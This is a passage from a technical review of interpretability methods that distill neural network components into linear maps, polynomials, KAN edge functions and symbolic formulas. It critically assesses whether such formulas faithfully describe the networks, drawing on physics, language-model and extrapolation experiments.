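Results on other models suggest that a linear map might do well. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) replaced single MLPs in six language models with the best-fitting linear map. In GPT-2 Large, this raised perplexity by 0.38% to 3.7%, depending on the layer. In Pythia-2.8B, the rise was 1.9% for layer 10 but 513% for layer 0. The least harmful of Tan and colleagues' replacements raised Qwen's perplexity by 4.1%, but the comparison is loose because the models differ and Balogh's maps keep every dimension. A map for one layer of GPT-2 Large has over 1.6 million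 weights, too many for anyone to read as a formula.

Neurons in an MLP respond differently on either side of a threshold, which a linear map cannot reproduce. Yet replacing some MLP layers with a linear map degrades performance by under 1%, so a small drop in a replacement test is no evidence that a surrogate has captured anything nonlinear.

Balogh also trained a simple classifier to choose between the linear map and the original MLP for each token. In the GPT-2 models, it could send between 25% and 56% of tokens to the linear map while raising perplexity by less than 1%. For most tokens the choice made almost no difference to the loss, but a small minority needed the MLP.

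That minority is hard to identify in advance. Balogh listed 221 tokens that seemed to need the MLP in one layer of GPT-2 Medium, then looked for them in other Wikipedia articles. Of the 149 that turned up, only 47 still needed the MLP, and 40 did better with the linear map. Whether a token needs the MLP depends on its context, not on which token it is. This makes the problem of the rare special rule harder to solve, because a surrogate can get a low average loss from the easy tokens, and a researcher cannot find the difficult ones to test it on by making a list of words.

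### Polynomials derived from the weights

In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) calculate a polynomial approximation directly from the weights, without a search or recorded inputs and outputs. They assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with a known mean and covariance, and find the polynomial with the smallest mean squared error over that distribution. The method works for MLPs with one hidden layer and for the gated layers that Qwen and many other recent models use instead.

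The assumption makes the calculation possible because a weighted sum of Gaussian inputs is also Gaussian. As in ordinary least squares, the coefficients of the best linear approximation to a function f are

β = Cov(x)⁻¹ · Cov(x, f(x))

Take one neuron φ(y), where y is its weighted sum including the bias. A result called Stein's lemma gives its covariance with each input:

Cov(φ(y), xⱼ) = Cov(y, xⱼ) · (average slope of φ at y)

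ReLU has a slope of 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, so the average slope is the probability that the neuron is on. The best linear approximation multiplies the neuron's weights by this probability.

For example, suppose the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) receives two independent Gaussian inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. It outputs a positive value 24% of the time, and its best linear approximation is 0.20 + 0.24x₁ + 0.24x₂, with an R² of 0.48. With s = x₁ + x₂, the best quadratic is about −0.02 + 0.24s + 0.11s², which raises the R² to 0.88. But the quadratic also curves upward on the side where the neuron outputs 0. At (−4, −4), it gives 5.1 instead of 0.

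A different assumption about the inputs gives a different formula. If each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the best linear approximation is 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.25, with slopes more than twice as steep. Belrose and Rigg chose the Gaussian because it has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given mean and covariance, so it assumes the least additional structure. They hope to find features of the model itself, not of its training data. Their formula depends less on the details of a dataset than one fitted to samples, but it still describes the network's average behavior over one particular distribution.

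Belrose and Rigg tested the method on a network with one hidden layer that classifies MNIST digits. They assumed the inputs came from a mixture of ten Gaussians, one for each digit. Quadratics explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs, measured on samples from this mixture and not on real images. A 784-pixel image has 307,720 products of two pixels (counting squares), so the exact solution would need a matrix with about 95 billion entries. They instead started from the exact solution for a simpler Gaussian and improved it by gradient descent, so the quadratics were not quite in closed form.

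The linear approximation depends on only ten directions in the 784-dimensional space of images, one for each output. Belrose and Rigg also removed these directions from the test images one at a time. The original ReLU network's accuracy fell along with that of its approximations. It was below 50% after four directions were removed and about the level of guessing after all ten, although people could still read the altered digits easily.

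This intervention on the network's inputs is good evidence that the network relies on those ten directions. Belrose and Rigg take it to show that the approximation captures the network's behavior off-distribution. But any network that classifies digits well probably relies on similar directions, so the same attack might work on a network that computes its answers in quite different steps. A more informative test would find a direction that matters to this network but not to another with the same accuracy, and check whether the polynomial distinguishes the two networks. The attack also changes no internal values, so it cannot show whether the hidden neurons compute anything like the terms of a quadratic.

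### From digits to language

Belrose and Rigg leave transformers to future work, and size is one obstacle. For an MLP with 1,536 inputs, a quadratic has about 1.2 million products for each output. That is too many to read one by one, so a reader would have to look for a few dominant patterns in the coefficients, as Belrose and Rigg do for digits.

A language model's internal vectors may also be too far from Gaussian. In *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, Boix-Adsera (2025) distilled the middle MLPs of three small language models into either smaller MLPs or mixtures of experts, each of which has thousands of very small MLPs and uses only a few of them on each input. On the models' real internal vectors, the mixtures matched the original layer better than MLPs with as many active neurons. This advantage disappeared when Boix-Adsera repeated the experiment on Gaussian vectors with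 the same average and covariance.

The original layer had the same weights in both experiments, but its behavior looked like a collection of special cases only on real inputs. A polynomial derived by assuming Gaussian inputs would therefore probably miss this structure, however small its error on Gaussian samples.

Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, fitted polynomials to real internal vectors from GPT-2 Small. Balogh subtracted the best linear approximation from each MLP's output and tried to predict the nonlinear remainder with polynomials of degree 2 to 7 in 50 principal components. For the tenth of tokens with the largest remainders, the R² on held-out data never exceeded 0.06 in layer 9 or 0.26 in layer 11. Sorting these tokens into groups and fitting a separate cubic to each group did not help.

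These figures don't contradict the 95% for MNIST, because that figure includes the linear part and Balogh's exclude it. Balogh's figures may also reflect a shortage of data, since a full cubic in 50 variables has 23,426 terms and the fits used only about 7,000 tokens. Balogh reports similar results with ten components, where a cubic has only 286 terms, but ten components leave out much of the input. The experiment shows that these polynomials cannot predict the remainder, but some other smooth formula might.

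Balogh's explanation is that the layers switch between cases instead of computing a smooth function. In layer 11, seven neurons are active on most tokens. An eighth neuron is active on only 0.5% of the tokens where all seven are active, but on 94.7% of those where none are. No difference nearly as large appeared in 1,000 random groups of neurons with similar activity rates, or in an untrained network. If Balogh is right, a logic formula would describe part of what this layer does better than a polynomial would. It could not describe the whole layer, because the sizes of the active neurons' outputs also help predict how strongly the layer acts on a token.

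### Every edge function in a small language model

A KAN avoids the problem of many inputs because each of its edge functions has only one. Alves and Vicente (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, trained a six-layer language model, with a KAN in place of each MLP, on 60,000 short conversations with a fictional fish. Each KAN connects 384 inputs to 384 outputs, which gives 147,456 edge functions per layer and 884,736 in total.

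Alves and Vicente reconstructed and measured all of them. Only 0.4% were inactive, and 87.8% differed noticeably from a straight line. But they fitted formulas only to the 50 most active edge functions in each layer, 300 in total, or about one in 3,000. The library had six forms: a straight line, a quadratic, a cubic, two S-shaped curves (sigmoid and tanh), and x²/(1 + e⁻ˣ). They counted a fit as successful if its R² over the edge function's grid range was above 0.99.

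The success rate depended mostly on the grid size, which is the number of pieces in each spline.

| Network | Share of the most active edge functions that a formula fits |
|---|---|
| Grid size 2, trained | 93–97% |
| Grid size 2, untrained | about 63% |
| Grid size 5, trained | 18.7% |
| Grid size 10, trained | 13.3% |

The high fit rate at grid size 2 comes largely from the simplicity of the splines. A cubic spline with two pieces has five coefficients, only one more than a single cubic, so nearly every curve it can represent is close to a cubic. Cubics were also the most frequent best fit. Even before training, short formulas fit almost two thirds of the network's edge functions, and training adds about 30 percentage points. Alves and Vicente found the same pattern when they trained the model on BabyLM, a standard collection of simple English text, where the rate was 64.3% before training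 and 92.8% after.

Splines with more pieces can follow more complicated curves, and the trained networks learned such curves. Alves and Vicente stress that the networks with larger grids reached a comparable loss, so poor training does not explain the drop. But the loss did rise, from 0.288 at grid size 2 to 0.312 at 5 and 0.371 at 10, even though the last network was trained for longer. A researcher who wants readable edge functions in a model like this therefore has to choose a small grid, and cannot rely on training to produce them.

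Even a near-perfect fit on a bounded range does not identify the function. Between −1 and 1, the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and the cubic 0.5 + x/4 − x³/48 never differ by more than 0.002, so each would fit the other with an R² far above 0.99. At x = 10, however, the sigmoid is almost exactly 1 and the cubic is −17.8. A reader would also interpret the two formulas differently, since only the sigmoid acts like a soft switch. Alves and Vicente therefore describe their fits as a check on smoothness and complexity, and leave any claim about laws until after a wider search over formulas with tests on held-out ranges.

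They ran a pruning test on the working network but did not put the formulas back into it. They ranked all the edge functions by activity, meaning how much each curve varies, and set the least active to zero. Removing the least active 30% raised the loss from 0.282 to 0.290, while removing a random 30% raised it to 0.480. A measurement taken from the curves alone can therefore predict which connections can be removed with little effect on the loss.

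Pruning removes the least active edge functions, and the formulas describe the most active ones, so pruning doesn't test the formulas. An ordinary MLP version of the model also tolerated pruning. When Alves and Vicente removed 40% of its neurons, ranked by their activity on data, the loss rose by 0.029, compared with 0.021 for the KAN. A direct test of the formulas would replace the 300 edge functions with them and measure the loss.

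The audit also explains only a model that Alves and Vicente built to be readable. That model predicted somewhat worse than an MLP version, with a loss of 0.288 on the fish conversations compared with 0.277. When trained on BabyLM, it chose the grammatical sentence of a pair about 59% of the time, compared with about 63% for the MLP version and 50% for guessing. Each edge function is easy to plot, but every output of a layer is the sum of 384 of them.

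### Formulas for a model's answers

One can also keep the number of inputs small by distilling a model's answers instead of its parts. Tan and colleagues did this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which they asked to add and multiply three-digit numbers, convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, and count the ones in a string of six ones and zeros. For each question, a program wrote a prompt, let Llama generate up to 250 tokens, and extracted the final number from the text. PySR received only the numbers in the question and the extracted answer.

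The teacher here is the prompt, model and extraction program combined. If the program sometimes extracted an intermediate number from Llama's working instead of its final answer, the mistake would enter the formula as if Llama had made it.

As with addition, the correct equations for multiplication and temperature conversion were on the Pareto front, but PySR's score selected others. For counting, the correct equation was not on the front. The formula selected for multiplication was

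x₀·x₁ + x₁/(1.66 − 31.3·sin(x₀))

For 484 × 726, the second term changes the correct product of 351,384 by about −165. The formula is good evidence that some of the answers were wrong, but poor evidence of how they were wrong. The sine of a whole number in radians varies irregularly from one number to the next, so a search can use it to fit scattered errors in a sample.

When x₀ is 132, the formula's denominator is almost zero. Even allowing for rounding in the printed constants, the second term is then at least 100x₁ in magnitude, while the correct product is 132x₁. Unless Llama makes enormous mistakes whenever the first number is 132, the formula is wrong there. Comparing the selected formula with plain x₀·x₁ on new pairs of numbers would show whether the extra term describes Llama's errors in general or only those in the sample.

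Even a formula that predicted all of a model's answers would not describe any particular part of the model. For example, nobody could have guessed from the answers of Yip and colleagues' small transformer that its MLP approximates an integral.

The counting task hardly needs a formula, because there are only 64 possible strings and a researcher could tabulate Llama's answers to all of them. The selected formula contains only the first four of the six digits, which implies that changing the last two never changes Llama's answer.

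## Physical laws extracted from neural networks

In physics experiments, researchers often know the true law because they wrote the simulation that produced the training data. They can therefore compare an extracted formula with both the law and the network, and it may match only one of them.

Suppose a ReLU network learns the strength of gravity, 1/r², from examples with distances between 1 and 3. If no neuron switches on or off beyond r = 3, the network's output there is a straight line. If that line is tangent to the curve at r = 3, its equation is 1/9 − (2/27)(r − 3). At r = 6, the network then outputs −0.11, a repulsive force, while 1/r² is 0.03. Symbolic regression on the training range would probably return 1/r², which gives the correct strength of gravity at r = 6 but not the network's output.

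### Forces as messages

Cranmer and colleagues modeled interacting particles with graph networks, which consist of two MLPs. The first, the message function, takes a pair of particles and outputs a list of numbers called a message. The network adds up the messages that each particle receives. The second MLP, the node function, takes this sum and the particle's own properties and predicts the particle's acceleration. Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, since a particle's acceleration is the sum of the forces on it divided by its mass. But the network is trained only to match accelerations, so its messages don't have to be forces.

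Cranmer and colleagues simulated four or eight particles under several forces and varied how much information a message could carry. Some networks used messages with 100 components. Others had a narrow channel, with as many components as the space had dimensions (two or three). Two further versions had a wide channel and a penalty that discouraged the network from using all of it. One penalized the size of the messages (L1), and the other penalized their divergence from random noise (KL).

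Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment in two dimensions and added a version that prunes the channel during training by switching off the components that vary least. They say pruning does not require knowing the right number of components in advance, although in these tests it stopped at the true number.

The table shows how well a linear combination of the true forces fitted the messages, and how often symbolic regression found the right form of law. Cranmer and colleagues' eight cases are four forces, each in two and three dimensions. Tan and colleagues' eight cases are two message components for each of four forces.

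| Message channel | R² of messages against true forces (Cranmer) | Laws found (Cranmer) | Laws found (Tan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, no penalty | 0.00–0.04 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Narrow | 0.95–1.00 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Wide, L1 penalty | 0.98–1.00, but 0.00 for charges | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Wide, KL penalty | 0.19–0.88 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Pruned | – | – | 8 of 8 |

Accuracy does not explain these differences, because a network can predict well without containing a readable law. For springs in two dimensions, Cranmer and colleagues' wide and narrow networks had nearly equal test errors (0.047 and 0.046), but the messages had an R² of 0.03 in the wide network and 1.00 in the narrow one. A network that predicts badly can also yield a correct formula. In Tan and colleagues' spring experiment, the network with the KL penalty had 30 times the error of the unpenalized one, yet symbolic regression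 found the right form of law in both of its messages.

### Why a narrow channel helps

Cranmer and colleagues give a short argument for why the messages should be forces. Leave mass aside, and suppose the node function N turns the summed messages into the correct total force for any number of neighbours. With one neighbour, N(e₁) = f₁, where e₁ is the message and f₁ the force. With two neighbours,

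N(e₁ + e₂) = f₁ + f₂ = N(e₁) + N(e₂)

A continuous function with this property is linear. If a message has as many components as the force and N is invertible, each message is a linear transformation of the force, such as a rotation.

A message with more components than the force can also carry unrelated functions. Suppose the force f has one component and the message has two, f + g and g, where g is any function of the two particles. The node function can subtract the second sum from the first and recover the total force exactly. If g is 10·sin(r), both message components will look mostly like a sine wave, and a formula for either would be faithful to the network but useless to a physicist. If the message had only one component, it could not include an arbitrary g, because the node function would have no second sum to subtract.

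The argument assumes perfect predictions, so the measured R² values are still necessary evidence. They make this a stronger case than most symbolic distillations, because the formula describes a value inside the network and not only its final output. One message in a network trained on the 1/r² force in three dimensions came out as

(0.021·m₂Δx − 0.077·m₂Δy)/r³

where m₂ is the other particle's mass and Δx and Δy are displacements. Dividing a displacement by r³ gives a quantity that falls off as 1/r², so this is a mixture of two components of an inverse-square law.

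The receiving particle's mass, m₁, is missing from the formula, although gravitational force is proportional to m₁m₂. Tan and colleagues found the same omission in their own formulas and point out that the network can compute accelerations in two ways. The message function can compute forces, which the node function divides by m₁, or it can compute accelerations, which the node function passes on. Both give the same predictions, and the formulas suggest the second. A researcher could test this by doubling m₁ in the node function's input while holding the messages fixed. The predicted acceleration would halve if the node function divides by m₁ and stay the same if it does not.

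The formulas do not describe the steps inside the message function. Both teams gave the search the displacements and the distance r as variables, but the network received only positions. How its ReLU neurons compute something like 1/r³ from positions remains unexplained.

### How much of the law was built in

A graph network can learn a clean force law partly because its designers built in some of the physics, namely that particles interact in pairs and that the effects add up. A later project applied the same approach to 30 years of real trajectories of the Sun, planets and large moons, and *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) reports that the extracted formula was equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation. That network also had Newton's laws of motion built in, so it learned the form of the force from the data, but not the laws of motion.

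In another experiment, Tan and colleagues included the governing equation in the training objective. From only ten data points, the networks learned the solutions of a heat equation, a wave equation and a damped oscillator well enough for symbolic regression to recover all three in closed form. These formulas correctly describe the networks' outputs, but their correctness depends heavily on the equation the researchers supplied.

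Built-in structure makes a formula easier to test for faithfulness, because the researcher knows where in the network the force should be. It also separates the problem into parts, which symbolic regression does not do by itself. When Cranmer and colleagues ran symbolic regression on raw simulation data without a network, it found only meaningless equations that fitted poorly.

### The dark-matter formula

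Cranmer and colleagues' dark-matter network had no known law to recover. It was a graph network that predicted how much the density at each of 215,854 clumps, called halos, exceeds the average. The L1 penalty left only one message component that varied noticeably. Fitting the message and node functions separately gave

density excess = C₁ + e/(C₂ + C₃M)
e = Σ (C₄ + Mⱼ)/(C₅ + (C₆rⱼ)^C₇)

where M is the halo's own mass, the sum runs over its neighbours, and Mⱼ and rⱼ are their masses and distances. The formula's average error was 0.0882. A formula designed by hand, which adds up the mass within a fixed radius, had an error of 0.121.

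Cranmer and colleagues describe a neighbour's influence as falling with distance, but the fitted exponent C₇ is about 20, which makes the fall abrupt. A neighbour 10% inside a certain radius has 89% of its maximum weight, and one 10% outside has 13%. The formula therefore approximately sums the mass within a fixed radius, as the hand-designed one does. However, its constants come from the final refit to the simulation data, so the sharp edge is evidence about halos, and the network's own message function may fall off more gradually.

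When they held back the halos with a density excess above 1, the retrained network gave a formula of the same form, which was more accurate than the network on those halos. For any halo, the distance between their predictions is at least the difference between their errors, so on average they must differ by at least the network's error minus the formula's:

0.142 − 0.0892 ≈ 0.053

On the training data, the same calculation gives a minimum disagreement of only 0.018. The more the formula outperforms the network on the held-back halos, the larger the minimum disagreement on those halos.

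The average disagreement could also be as large as 0.142 + 0.0892 ≈ 0.231. The published errors therefore do not show whether the formula is closer to the network or to the simulation on these halos. Comparing the formula's predictions directly with the network's would show this.

### The Lorenz system

Tan and colleagues found another formula that beat its teacher. The Lorenz system is a standard example of chaos, with three variables that change at the rates

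dx/dt = 10(y − x)
dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − 2.7z

Tan and colleagues mixed the variables into ten observed signals with a fixed random linear map. Their network has a linear encoder that compresses the signals to three numbers, an MLP that predicts how fast those numbers change, and a linear decoder. Since the encoder and decoder cannot compute products, the MLP has to learn all the nonlinear dynamics. The researchers then used symbolic regression to replace the MLP with three formulas.

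Tan and colleagues trained the network on one long trajectory. On a later stretch of that trajectory, the mean squared error was 8.2 for the network and 15.7 for the formulas, both tiny compared with a variance of about 8,600. Over 200 new trajectories with random starting points, the formulas had substantially lower errors than the network. The researchers suggest that the network had overfitted to the training trajectory and learned piecewise rules that did not generalize. If so, the formulas left those rules out and cannot be used to explain why the network failed on new trajectories.

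The formulas are not the Lorenz equations either. Tan and colleagues attribute the differences to the encoder's arbitrary coordinates and to the MLP's inaccuracies. Coordinates can explain only some of the differences, because the Lorenz equations have no cubic terms and a linear change of coordinates cannot create them. Two of the three formulas contain cubic terms, one of them about 0.01 times one variable times the square of another. These terms must come from errors in the MLP or in the search. If removing them and refitting the rest made the formulas agree less well with the MLP on fresh inputs, the terms would probably reflect what the MLP computes.

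### Five laws from one transformer

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested a network with much less built-in physics. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. The transformer received the positions of the planets and the sun as tokens, with each coordinate assigned to one of 7,000 bins, and learned to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

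The transformer outputs positions, not forces, so it was trained further on examples labelled with the size of the force. PySR was then run on its force predictions, with the true masses and distance as variables. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r². PySR found a different law in each of five samples of predictions, and none was Newton's.

| Sample | Formula found, up to a constant factor |
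|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45)/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

A simple control method predicted forces by averaging the two labelled cases with the most similar true masses, positions and velocities. PySR recovered Newton's law from those predictions in all five samples. The search could therefore find the law when the predictions followed it, which is good evidence that the transformer's force predictions did not.

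Vafa and colleagues also conclude that the transformer behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. The experiment supports this conclusion less well. All five samples were random draws of 1,000 points from the same test set, and one fine-tuned transformer made all the predictions. A single function cannot depend only on m₁ in one random draw and only on m₂ in another, so at most one of the five formulas can describe the transformer's function, and probably none does.

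Three of the formulas do not contain the distance. Planets in these simulations have masses of at most 0.001, so formula 2 is always about 0.54 if m₁ is the planet's mass, and formula 5 is always about 0.86 if m₂ is. One of the two is therefore practically a constant. The paper gives no fit errors, but the search most likely failed to find any good short formula, since it returned near-constants and nested cosines. That failure is informative about the transformer, unlike the formulas themselves.

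The comparison with the control is also somewhat unequal. A planet's orbit barely depends on its own mass, so the transformer could hardly infer the mass from positions, whereas the control received it directly. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated by including two labelled points from each test system in the training data. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably. The formula extracted from this transformer was m₁/exp(r), which decreases with distance but is still wrong.

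### Did fine-tuning change the answer?

The extra training is a problem for faithfulness because the formulas describe a fine-tuned network, not the one that predicted orbits. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) makes a broader version of this objection in its subtitle, *Invasive Adaptation Corrupts Latent Physics*. It also cites interpretability studies suggesting that networks can develop causal structure without special constraints.

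Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to see what it would carry over to a new task. They argue that a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should easily learn to predict forces. This is a reasonable test of usefulness, but it cannot show how the original network computed positions.

The force would also have been hard to read from the predicted positions, which are rounded to bins 100/7,000 ≈ 0.014 astronomical units (AU) wide, where 1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Over one week, the Sun's pull changes the Earth's step between successive positions by about 0.0145 AU, or roughly one bin. For planets farther out, the change is smaller than a bin.

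### Kepler's method and Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to those bins. Each bin starts with a random vector, so the transformer has to learn from data which bins are neighbours. In the transformer that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear readout of a coordinate from its bin's vector had an R² of only 0.86, which turned a circular orbit into a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate positions, the transformer could not compute accurate distances or the force that depends on them.

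Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on the continuous coordinates of one planet orbiting a fixed sun. They added noise to the input positions during training, which made the transformers more robust to their own small errors. They also varied how many past positions a transformer could use, and tested how well a linear readout of its internal values recovered different physical quantities.

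| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The paper concludes that the short-context transformer computes the force and then the next position, as Newton would. The long-context transformer fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues along it, more like Kepler. It also predicts more accurately, because using many positions averages out noise.

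Here, a true law could be an unfaithful description of the network. Suppose a researcher computes accelerations from the long-context transformer's predicted positions and runs symbolic regression on them. A planet that follows an ellipse according to Kepler's laws has an acceleration proportional to 1/r², so if the predictions are accurate enough, the search should return Newton's law. The formula would be true of planets and match the transformer's outputs on ordinary orbits, but the transformer would have produced those outputs by continuing an ellipse.

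A sudden push to the planet halfway through the 100 positions could distinguish the two methods. Newton's method needs only the last two positions, so it would predict the new orbit correctly, while an ellipse fitted to all 100 would mix the old orbit with the new one. Liu and colleagues speculate that force-based networks would do better in unfamiliar situations.

Their evidence about the steps is also indirect. With the sun's mass fixed, two successive positions determine both the force and the ellipse, so both transformers have enough information to compute either. The readouts therefore show which quantity is easier to extract, but not which one the transformer uses. A better test would be to change the internal value for the force and see how the predicted position changes. Liu and colleagues did not extract formulas, and they note that turning a readable force into an explicit law would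 take a further step such as symbolic regression.

*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) uses a design that could help separate these explanations. It compares planetary transformers trained on the same 100,000 trajectories, including controls that receive the same velocities and masses. The test sets in each pair differ in one parameter, such as the star's mass, with the other random choices held fixed. Differences in training data or in the random draw of test orbits therefore cannot explain why two transformers respond differently to such a change.

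### When a formula beats its teacher

One way to read a result like the dark-matter formula or the Lorenz formulas is as a discovery. In this reading, the network separated a hard problem into manageable parts and learned an approximate version of the law, and the search then removed the network's errors. Cranmer and colleagues take this view when they suggest that short formulas generalize well because simple mathematics describes the physical world so well. Two networks trained on different portions of the data yielded the same form of dark-matter formula, which suggests that it was not an accident of one search.

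On the other reading, the formula fails as a description of the network, because the network's errors are part of what it computes and the formula omits them. An engineer who used the Lorenz formulas to predict when the network would fail would be too optimistic. The same objection applies to the logic-gate students that were more accurate than their teachers.

A formula distilled from a neural network can be accurate both as a description of the world and as a description of the network, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A cosmologist can test a dark-matter formula on new simulations without using the network. Someone who wants to explain the network has to compare the formula with the network's predictions, especially where those predictions are wrong.

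The formula's lower error could have come from the form that the network suggested, the search's preference for short expressions, or the refit to the simulation data, although the word "distillation" suggests that the improvement was already inside the network. Cranmer and colleagues could isolate the effect of the refit by fitting the constants to the network's outputs on the training halos and testing the formula on the held-back ones. If its error stayed near 0.089, the refit would not explain its advantage. If the error rose toward the network's 0.142, much of the advantage would have come from the simulation data rather than from anything the network had learned.

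## Tests outside the training distribution

The dark-matter and Lorenz formulas predicted new cases better than the networks they came from. A surrogate can also do far worse than its teacher on new inputs. In both cases, the surrogate no longer describes its teacher on the new inputs, no matter how well it fitted the original sample.

### How a close fit breaks down

Between −1 and 1, the cubic x − x³/6 never differs from sin(x) by more than 0.01. At x = 3, the cubic gives −1.5, while the sine is 0.14. If a researcher records a component's outputs only for inputs between −1 and 1, and those outputs are too irregular for any short formula to fit more closely than 0.01, the researcher cannot tell from the data which of the two describes the component better. The search settings then determine the result, regardless of what the component does at x = 3. PySR would probably return the sine, which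 is shorter, but a search limited to arithmetic would have to return something like the cubic.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes such ties as a general problem, in which a method can narrow the explanation only to a class of equivalent ones. The paper attributes the failure of some probes (simple readouts of a network's internal values) on shifted data to the same problem, since the training data did not determine which features should carry over.

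A formula with the right form can still drift from the true solution outside the fitted range. In one experiment by Tan and colleagues, the true solution was a damped oscillation with a frequency of 19.90, and the extracted formula had a frequency of 19.63. The two stay nearly in phase over the fitted range, from t = 0 to 1. By t = 12 they are half a cycle apart, but the oscillation has almost died out.

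A sample can also miss a behavior entirely. Suppose the component computes sin(x) up to x = 2 and returns 0 above that. A sample drawn from −1 to 1 would not reveal the cut-off, however many points it included.

Outside the training data, a surrogate's behavior comes from the functions in its symbolic language. A polynomial eventually grows without limit, a sine keeps repeating, and 1/x diverges near zero. *Kolmogorov-Arnold networks in nuclear binding energy prediction* (2024) reports this effect in KANs trained to predict nuclear binding energies. Beyond the training data, the polynomial behavior at the boundaries influenced the predictions more than the intended activation functions did.

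When several surrogates are chained, an error in one can cause errors in the next. While x stays between −1 and 1, the component after our sine receives only values between −0.84 and 0.84. At x = 3, the real sine would output 0.14, which is within that range, but the cubic outputs −1.5, which is far outside it. The second surrogate may then fail on an input that the original network would never have produced.

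### A spline beyond its grid

A KAN's behavior can change abruptly at the boundary of the training range. Each edge function is the sum of a spline and w₁ times a fixed smooth curve, x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), called the base function. The spline is zero outside a bounded region, so only the base function's term remains there. That term is close to 0 for large negative inputs and close to w₁x for large positive ones. *Convolutional Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) points out that if most inputs fall outside the grid, a KAN is no different from an MLP whose neurons use this base function.

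Data from inside the grid barely determine w₁, because the spline can compensate for almost any value. Suppose an edge function has learned sin(x) on a grid from −1 to 1. The spline term is the sine itself if w₁ = 0, and the sine minus the base function if w₁ = 1. Both versions look the same when plotted over the grid, but at x = 3 the first gives 0 and the second gives 2.86.

All the functions in this table can match sin(x) to within 0.01 between −1 and 1.

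| Function | Output at x = 3 |
|---|---|
| sin(x) | 0.14 |
| x − x³/6 | −1.5 |
| KAN edge function with w₁ = 0 | 0 |
| KAN edge function with w₁ = 1 | 2.86 |
| KAN edge function with inputs clipped to the grid | 0.84 |
| ReLU network that continues in a straight line from x = 1 | 1.92 |

The same trained curves could behave differently in another program, because programs handle the edge of the grid in different ways. Some add extra knots (the points where the pieces join) outside the grid, so that the spline falls gradually to zero. With cubic pieces 0.4 wide, it would reach zero at x = 2.2. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) shows that without the extra knots, the curve flattens near the edges. *KANLab* (2026), an interactive tool for training KANs, clips each spline's input to the range from −6 to 6, so an input of 9 gives the same output as an input of 6.

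Outside the KAN's grid, an extracted formula such as sin(x) continues as a sine, while the KAN drops to 0 or climbs to 2.86. The nuclear physics paper suggests using symbolic regression to improve extrapolation. That may well help to predict unknown nuclei, but not to describe how the KAN behaves outside its grid.

### Measured extrapolation in KANs

*Spline KAN Pocket*, a small online demonstration, compares a piecewise-linear KAN with an MLP that has the same number of parameters, 641. The KAN was more accurate inside the training square, with a root-mean-square error of 0.0075 against the MLP's 0.0192, but less accurate in the surrounding ring, where its error was 0.991 and the MLP's was 0.606. This is a single test on one function.

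In *seqKAN*, Boura and Konstantopoulos (2025) ran a more demanding test with a simulated pendulum whose string keeps getting longer. Each network received ten successive angles and angular velocities, but not the string's length, and had to predict whether the pendulum's energy was increasing. One test set covered the same string lengths as training, and another covered longer strings. The comparison included recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a vector, called the state, from each step to the next. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

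| Network | Familiar lengths | Longer strings |
|---|---|---|
| seqKAN | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| seqKAN, wider version | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Simple recurrent network | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| LSTM, a more elaborate recurrent network | 0.98 | 0.68 |

The LSTM was the most accurate network on string lengths within the training range, but it lost more accuracy on other lengths than any network except the wider seqKAN. Accuracy within the training range is therefore a poor guide to extrapolation. The two KANs also differed greatly. The wider one did not use earlier time steps, which it needed to infer the string's length, whereas the narrower one was designed to receive the previous step's values directly. A longer string also swings more slowly, so the angular velocities may have stayed within the splines' grids.

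Boura and Konstantopoulos read a formula from the plotted edge functions, roughly ω² + (Δθ)² + (Δω)³, where ω is the previous angular velocity and Δθ and Δω are the latest changes in angle and angular velocity. They report that it correlates almost perfectly with an approximation of the true law, even for the longer strings. But they left out the scaling of each term and did not compare the formula's outputs with the network's. They also concede that the match could look like coincidence, since the law multiplies and divides quantities that the formula adds.

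Faroughi and colleagues trained a network on x² for inputs from 0 to 5, and it continued to follow the parabola beyond 5. This was an easy case because the finished network was itself a formula and its function library contained x². They write that their method does not fully solve the problem of extrapolation.

### Simplified transformers on unfamiliar inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) compared transformers with simplified copies. They did not extract formulas, but their copies are surrogates in the same sense, and they directly measured the copies' agreement with the original transformers.

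The transformers had two layers and learned to complete strings of nested brackets of 20 types, such as ([]{}). Training strings were at most ten brackets deep. The second layer uses attention to find the most recent unclosed bracket. In attention, each position in a text takes information from earlier positions, and takes more from those whose key vectors more closely match its query vector.

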